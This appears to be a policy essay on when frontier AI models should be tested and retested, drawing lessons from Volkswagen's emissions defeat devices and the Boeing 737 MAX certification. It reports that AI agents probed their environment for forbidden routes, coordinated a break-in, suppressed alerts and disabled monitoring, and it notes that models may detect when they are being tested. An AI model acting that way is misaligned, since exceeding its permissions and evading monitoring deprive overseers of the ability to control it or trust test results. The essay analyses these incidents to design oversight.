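A developer cannot avoid a compute milestone by calling its model a prototype. If tests were due at 10^25 operations and at every doubling after that, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 would be tested four times. A series of tests can also reveal a trend. OpenAI found afterward that, during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden routes more and more often.

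However, compute milestones miss changes that take little compute. OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, according to a summary by the investigator from Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which probably explains part of the difference. The share also depends on how many agents were running on each model.

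Internal use is the hardest of the five to assign a date to, because developers run unfinished models constantly. Only a small number of people at OpenAI used the main model, so a duty that started when the fiftieth employee got access might not have covered it. It may be better to require developers to test how a version behaves before giving it access to the internet or to systems that hold real data, since access logs would show the date. This rule would have covered a training run in May in which OpenAI gave agents controlled internet access, but it might not have covered the July agents, which were not meant to have internet access.

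The July break-in is one reason to cover internal use, and an OpenAI disclosure in October is another. According to Boone, the company disclosed that agents in use internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Customers never had access to those agents, but the company's security staff relied on the monitoring.

A release to selected customers is easy to date, provided the law exempts outside evaluators, who need access to test. If the duty did not cover this stage, a developer could offer a preview to thousands of chosen businesses for months without having to test the model first. Anthropic's framework requires a system card only when a developer deploys a model for "general access", so, read literally, it would not require one for such a preview.

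General release is the easiest moment for outsiders to observe. Publication of a model's weights (its parameters) is just as visible and can come later, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law could require a separate test between the two, including an attempt to retrain the model.

The July incident also shows that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to shut the model down. By the end of that month, OpenAI had shut down all the workloads it had found that used the main model's family, stopped training the model and moved its weights to restricted storage. It could do this because it controlled the copies, whereas anyone could have kept running the model if the weights had been published. Theft of the weights creates much the same problem, but with no date known in advance before which an inspector could test, which is why Anthropic's framework would require security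 throughout development.

### How existing texts treat internal use

Under SB 53, developers must submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they specify in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Inspectors can check whether a developer met a three-month deadline, but they could disagree about whether a request for twelve months is reasonable. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets developers file the summaries confidentially, so outsiders have little chance to notice a weak one.

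Even quarterly reports can reach the state too late for it to intervene. If a developer's summaries were due at the end of June and September, the first to cover an attack that ended on July 13 would arrive 11 weeks afterward.

The EU's approach has a different gap. The code's lighter tests during development would probably not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, because the AI Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market. To apply them, an inspector would have had to show that the prototype was an early version of a product.

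In its June blueprint, OpenAI conceded that tests triggered by release may not give governments enough visibility. It therefore proposed that periodic outside assessments also cover "highly capable internal deployments". But the blueprint's clause on incident reports covers only incidents "involving deployed models". Less than six weeks later, there was an incident that mainly involved OpenAI's own research model and that this clause, read literally, might not have covered.

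Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover the models a developer offers to customers and any "substantially riskier" ones it uses internally. After the July break-in, most inspectors would probably call OpenAI's research model substantially riskier. But OpenAI would have had to decide after the May warnings and before the break-in.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a small experiment with a fixed delay, which its chief executive described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The delay is meant to slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

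An inspector could count the fourteen days, but would first have to know when training ended and whether the model advanced the frontier. A law could settle both questions by starting the period when the developer saves the final version of any model above a compute threshold. Fourteen days include only ten business days, half of what the EU code gives as an example of adequate time for evaluators. The wait also restricts only one kind of internal use, and it would not have stopped the July agents from running, because they were taking a test.

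The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the two-week wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits would total 84 days, and they would delay the process by less than that if researchers used the older model in the meantime. This is a small slowdown, but the wait could still be useful for testing. For that, a law would have to require that someone test the model during those two weeks and that a bad result extend the wait.

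### Why a test result goes out of date

Testers measure a model with particular tools, instructions and limits, and all of these can change after the test. A model without tools can only describe an attack, but one connected to a command line can try a step, read the error message and try again. Fine-tuning can strengthen a weak skill or stop the model from refusing requests, and better prompting can get it to divide a long task into parts and check each one.

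METR found that the July agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. A test that gives each task to one isolated agent would not measure what agents can do together. If a developer later added a feature that let agents share their work, the old test result would be weak evidence of what the new product could do, even if the weights were identical.

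A model's instructions can affect its behavior as much as its weights do. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but removing those instructions could undo most of the improvement in an afternoon. A duty to retest only when the weights change would not cover that removal.

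How long a model may reason also affects its behavior. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and it had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than customers get. If it later sold customers those budgets, tests run at the old limit would no longer cover what customers could do with the model.

### When to retest a model

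The existing texts differ on which later versions of a model need new testing or reporting. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. Developers adjust their models all the time, so the practical effect depends on how large a modification must be to require a report. The EU code requires another full assessment after some changes. OpenAI wants "clear thresholds" for retesting but does not propose any. Anthropic's triggers for a new system card are a material gain in capability and materially weaker safeguards.

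The safeguards trigger is useful because it covers changes that don't affect the model's ability, such as removing a filter. The capability trigger is circular. A developer has to judge whether a version is much more capable before it knows whether it must run a full test, but one purpose of testing is to find that out.

A fixed interval avoids this judgment. Inspectors would only have to check the date of the last test, and a developer could plan its staff and computing months ahead. But models do not change on a schedule. If changes come at random times, a six-month interval leaves a change untested for three months on average, and a three-month interval for six weeks. Shorter intervals also require more testers. Testing twenty models every six months would take 40 evaluations a year, before anything new was tested. The government agency in the earlier example could complete only 26. Many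 of those 40 evaluations would repeat tests on models that nobody had changed.

A measured trigger combines some of the advantages of both. The developer would run a short automatic test on each new version and do a full evaluation if the score rose by a set number of points. The rise should be measured from the last version that had a full evaluation, so that several small improvements can together trigger a new one.

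The short test needs enough tasks to distinguish improvement from luck. Suppose an unchanged model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, and a 5-point rise in its score triggers a full evaluation. Chance alone would trigger one about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it would do so only about 1 percent of the time. A short test also misses abilities it does not cover, so it cannot entirely replace scheduled evaluations.

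The most workable rule would probably require a full evaluation at a fixed interval, or earlier if the short test reaches its trigger or a listed event occurs. The list could include access to a new class of tools, a higher limit on reasoning, the removal of a safeguard and the publication of the weights. Inspectors can date each of these from the developer's records. An agency would have to update the list, because before May 2026 nobody would have thought to include a message board on a package server. The agency could also keep a power to order tests after unlisted events, and only those tests would depend on its judgment.

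### Whether repeated testing would slow gradual release

OpenAI warns against discouraging what it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases improvements in small steps and learns from how people use each one. A developer that improves its model every month would spend most of the year waiting if each version needed 20 business days with evaluators. It would probably save up its changes and release two large updates a year instead, each harder to test and harder for users to adapt to. Retesting could also delay an update that repairs a safeguard, leaving the public with the more dangerous version for another month.

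This is a good argument against fully evaluating every version, but a much weaker one against a short automatic test, which might take only hours and would let most small updates through. The law could also allow a developer to release a repair at once and test it afterward, if the update only adds restrictions and does not change the weights, tools or limits. An inspector could check that from the record of changes.

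Tests before internal use delay the developer's research, including work on safety, and the developer may have to repeat a test of an unfinished model when training ends. The early test would be shorter if it covered only dangerous behavior and containment, and the full measurement of abilities waited until the model was nearly finished. OpenAI already plans to run alignment evaluations, which examine whether models respect limits, on models that it uses only internally.

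Gradual release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw a version that turns out badly. Developers can't withdraw model weights once they have published them, so a delay of several weeks is easier to justify before publishing weights than before a monthly chatbot update.

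## Car emissions and aircraft certification as older test duties

For decades, car and aircraft manufacturers have had to test new products before selling them. The law in both industries specifies test methods and pass criteria far more exactly than any AI law does. Regulators still approved Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, which both turned out to do serious harm.

### A published driving cycle with a numeric limit

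To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include emissions results. During the test, the car runs on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, at a speed prescribed for each second. The main US cycle lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour, according to *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017). Instruments measure pollutants in the exhaust, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. The limit for the diesel cars in the Volkswagen case was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile.

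This duty fixes the act, the method and the pass criterion. Two inspectors testing the same car would get nearly the same measurement and reach the same verdict, regardless of their views on air pollution. Contag and colleagues explain that the test conditions are public so that an independent party can repeat the test fairly. But publication also tells manufacturers exactly which half hour of driving will be tested.

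### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realized by about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US emissions limit and sell well. Engineers working under them wrote software that detected the official driving cycles, so that the car ran its emission controls fully during a test and much less on the road.

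According to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Around 2012, parts failed in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start in road mode and to watch the steering wheel more closely, because drivers don't steer during tests on rollers. Volkswagen later installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

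Regulators would have found nothing by repeating the laboratory test, because the car's software would have detected the test every time. AI models that can detect tests create a similar problem, but nobody has to program them to do it.

### What the cars emitted on the road

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work to see how diesel cars performed in normal American driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the makes. The university identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

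| Car | NOx on five road routes | NOx on the US laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

The researchers also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometer, six times the limit and about 16 times its laboratory result. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control on, so even a road test could have missed the problem on an easy route. The road tests began with the engine warm, when emissions are usually lower, so a cold engine could not explain the difference.

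Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and warned against generalizing from so small a sample, but their results gave regulators a reason to question Volkswagen. For more than a year, the company offered explanations and supposed fixes while hiding the software. The EPA did not issue its notice of violation until September 2015, about 18 months after Volkswagen's staff learned of the study. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard.

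The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*, and about 11 million worldwide, according to Volkswagen. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, or roughly $7,300 per affected US car, on top of what it paid owners.

Volkswagen also had to accept an outside compliance monitor, on stricter terms than Illinois sets for auditors of AI developers. Volkswagen proposed three candidates, and the Justice Department chose one. During the monitor's three-year term, Volkswagen could not discuss hiring the monitor or the monitor's firm, and it could not hire either for at least two years afterward. An inspector can check most of these terms from letters and contracts.

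US law had banned such "defeat devices" long before 2015. The EPA had repeatedly found them since the 1970s, as Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. Volkswagen was not the only carmaker involved. Contag and colleagues found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. They also examined 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them, but many of the versions were for closely related Volkswagen models, so this does not mean that 44 percent of cars cheated. A ban on cheating is useful, but it deters less when the only required test can't detect it.

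### Europe's on-road test

European regulators had known for years that cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's scientists began studying an on-road test in 2007, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass both an on-road test and an improved laboratory test.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) still sets the procedure in law, down to the placement of the satellite antenna, but it fixes a range of conditions instead of a speed for every second. A trip must last 90 to 120 minutes, with about a third of the distance each at urban, rural and motorway speeds. It normally takes place between 0 and 30°C and no higher than 700 meters above sea level, with an allowance for somewhat harsher conditions. Within those bounds the route, traffic and weather differ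 from one trip to the next, so the car's software has no single speed profile to recognize. Manufacturers must also publish the results and make it possible for independent parties to test their cars on public roads.

A variable test creates a fairness problem that a fixed one does not. A tester who wants a car to fail could accelerate violently, while one who wants it to pass could drive gently. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) therefore added limits on "biased" driving. Inspectors check the recorded data afterward to see whether a trip stayed within the permitted range, so they can agree on whether a test was valid even though nobody could have predicted exactly how it would go.

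Portable instruments are also less precise than laboratory ones, so the law allows a margin. The limit for a diesel car on the road is

conformity factor × 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer

where 80 milligrams is the laboratory limit. The Commission has lowered the factor twice.

| Period | Conformity factor | Limit on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| From 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
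| From September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Europe thus accepted a looser limit at first in exchange for a less predictable test, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. It could tighten the limit later because the instruments improved.

The road test seems to have worked. The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road, and all of the roughly 90 certified by their manufacturers under the new procedure met their limits. Most of the older diesels emitted far more than the laboratory limits. The center is part of the Commission, so it was judging its own institution's policy, but the change is large. The finding applies only to the conditions that the rules cover, so a manufacturer could still design a car that runs clean at 5°C and dirty at −10°C. The Commission acknowledged that a single road test could not cover every situation and called for further tests on cars already in use.

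The newest European rules, Euro 7, have applied to new car types since November 29, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) keeps the on-road test, bans "manipulation devices" and requires sensors that monitor a car's emissions continuously while its owner drives it.

The Volkswagen case shows that engineers can design for a test that is known in advance and the same every time. It does not show that companies will game any precise rule, though it is often taken as proof of that. Europe responded by keeping the 80-milligram limit and writing a less predictable test procedure into law. Similarly, an AI law could fix the subjects, the number of tasks and the minimum effort, and have an evaluator draw the tasks shortly before the test. This would make it harder to train a model on the answers, though the model might still detect that it is being tested.

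### Aircraft certification and the manufacturer's own staff

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI regulation to be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, because they are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed badly. Like Anthropic's framework, the essay proposes having outsiders test frontier models and letting the government block those that fail.

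The FAA approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer first agrees with the agency on how it will show that the design meets each airworthiness standard, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test. Some standards are purely numerical. An airliner's structure, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, and must do so for at least three seconds. Once the design is certified, each aircraft only has to match that design.

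A modern airliner has to meet thousands of requirements, far more than the FAA's staff could check themselves, so the law lets the agency delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees. Under an authorization Boeing has held since 2009, selected Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply. The argument is that the company's engineers know the product best, which is also the argument for letting AI developers choose their own tests. An AI regulator that copied the FAA would therefore not necessarily provide the outside testing that Amodei wants.

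Manufacturers can also apply for an amended certificate when they change an existing design, and the checks then focus on the changes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737 and received its amended certificate on March 8, 2017.

### What the inquiries into the 737 MAX found

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

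Investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds when MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this simulator result.

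The committee's majority staff named "conflicted representation" as one of the main problems. They found several cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had not passed on important safety information. Similarly, some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software in 2006, but only inside the company.

Two other inquiries found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA understood MCAS too poorly to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

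The House report came from the Democratic majority's staff, but the other two inquiries support its main points about disclosure. None of this proves that delegation always fails. Airlines had become very safe under the same system, and an FAA engineer with the same incomplete documents might also have approved MCAS. But under delegation, the people best placed to notice a problem worked for Boeing, which would have to pay for any delay.

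### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but put more conditions on it.

| What the act requires | Whether two inspectors would agree on compliance |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers of airliners must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command | Usually, although "safety-critical" leaves some doubtful cases |
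| The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it | Yes, from a list of names |
| Managers may not interfere with those employees' work for the FAA | Only in clear cases, since pressure can be subtle |
| The FAA must validate assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates checks on critical design features | On whether the review took place, but not on whether it was good enough |

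The disclosure duty is the most useful of these for AI because it does not depend on a settled test. A similar law could require a developer to hand over every internal result on a listed danger, including results from tests it abandoned and results it considers unreliable. The FAA could have asked hard questions about the ten-second response without a perfect way to measure pilots' reactions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

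Exhaust gases and structural loads are physical quantities. Europe's rules require the instruments to be "traceable", meaning that an unbroken chain of comparisons connects each reading to an agreed reference. A reading of 88 milligrams therefore means the same in Turin as in Munich. Dangerous capability has no agreed unit, and a model's score depends heavily on how the testers elicited the capability.

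Scientists also agree that more NOx means more illness. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts of excess nitrogen oxide emissions* attributes about 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015 to diesel emissions above the legal limits. That figure comes from a model and could be off by a good deal, but a regulator can estimate what a lower limit would save. No one can yet estimate how many lives, if any, a ten-point lower score on a hacking test would save.

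Amodei writes that he waited to support binding rules because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for the risks, and a law could have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. He now considers the risks clear enough to regulate. The growth in models' hacking abilities supports his view that the risk is real, but it does not establish how to measure that risk or how much of it is too much.

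Aviation is more like AI in this respect than its numerical standards suggest. The 737 MAX's certification failed because of an assumption about how surprised pilots would behave, not because of the strength of the wings. Checking that kind of assumption is closer to judging how an attacker would use an AI model than to measuring a load. Even after decades of experience, the FAA's process was weakest where it depended on predicting how people would behave.

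The other large difference is that AI changes faster. Boeing applied for the MAX's amended certificate in 2012 and received it about five years later. Europe took ten years to go from its first studies of an on-road test to a binding requirement, and diesel engines in 2017 still produced the same gases as in 2007. Amodei writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A fixed test of AI models would therefore go out of date much sooner than an emissions test.

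Aircraft also stay closer to the design the regulator approved. An airline cannot connect a new flight-control system to a certified aircraft without further approval, whereas users give AI models new tools every day. Amodei limits the comparison to the present. He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, be less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and may need stricter controls than he now proposes.
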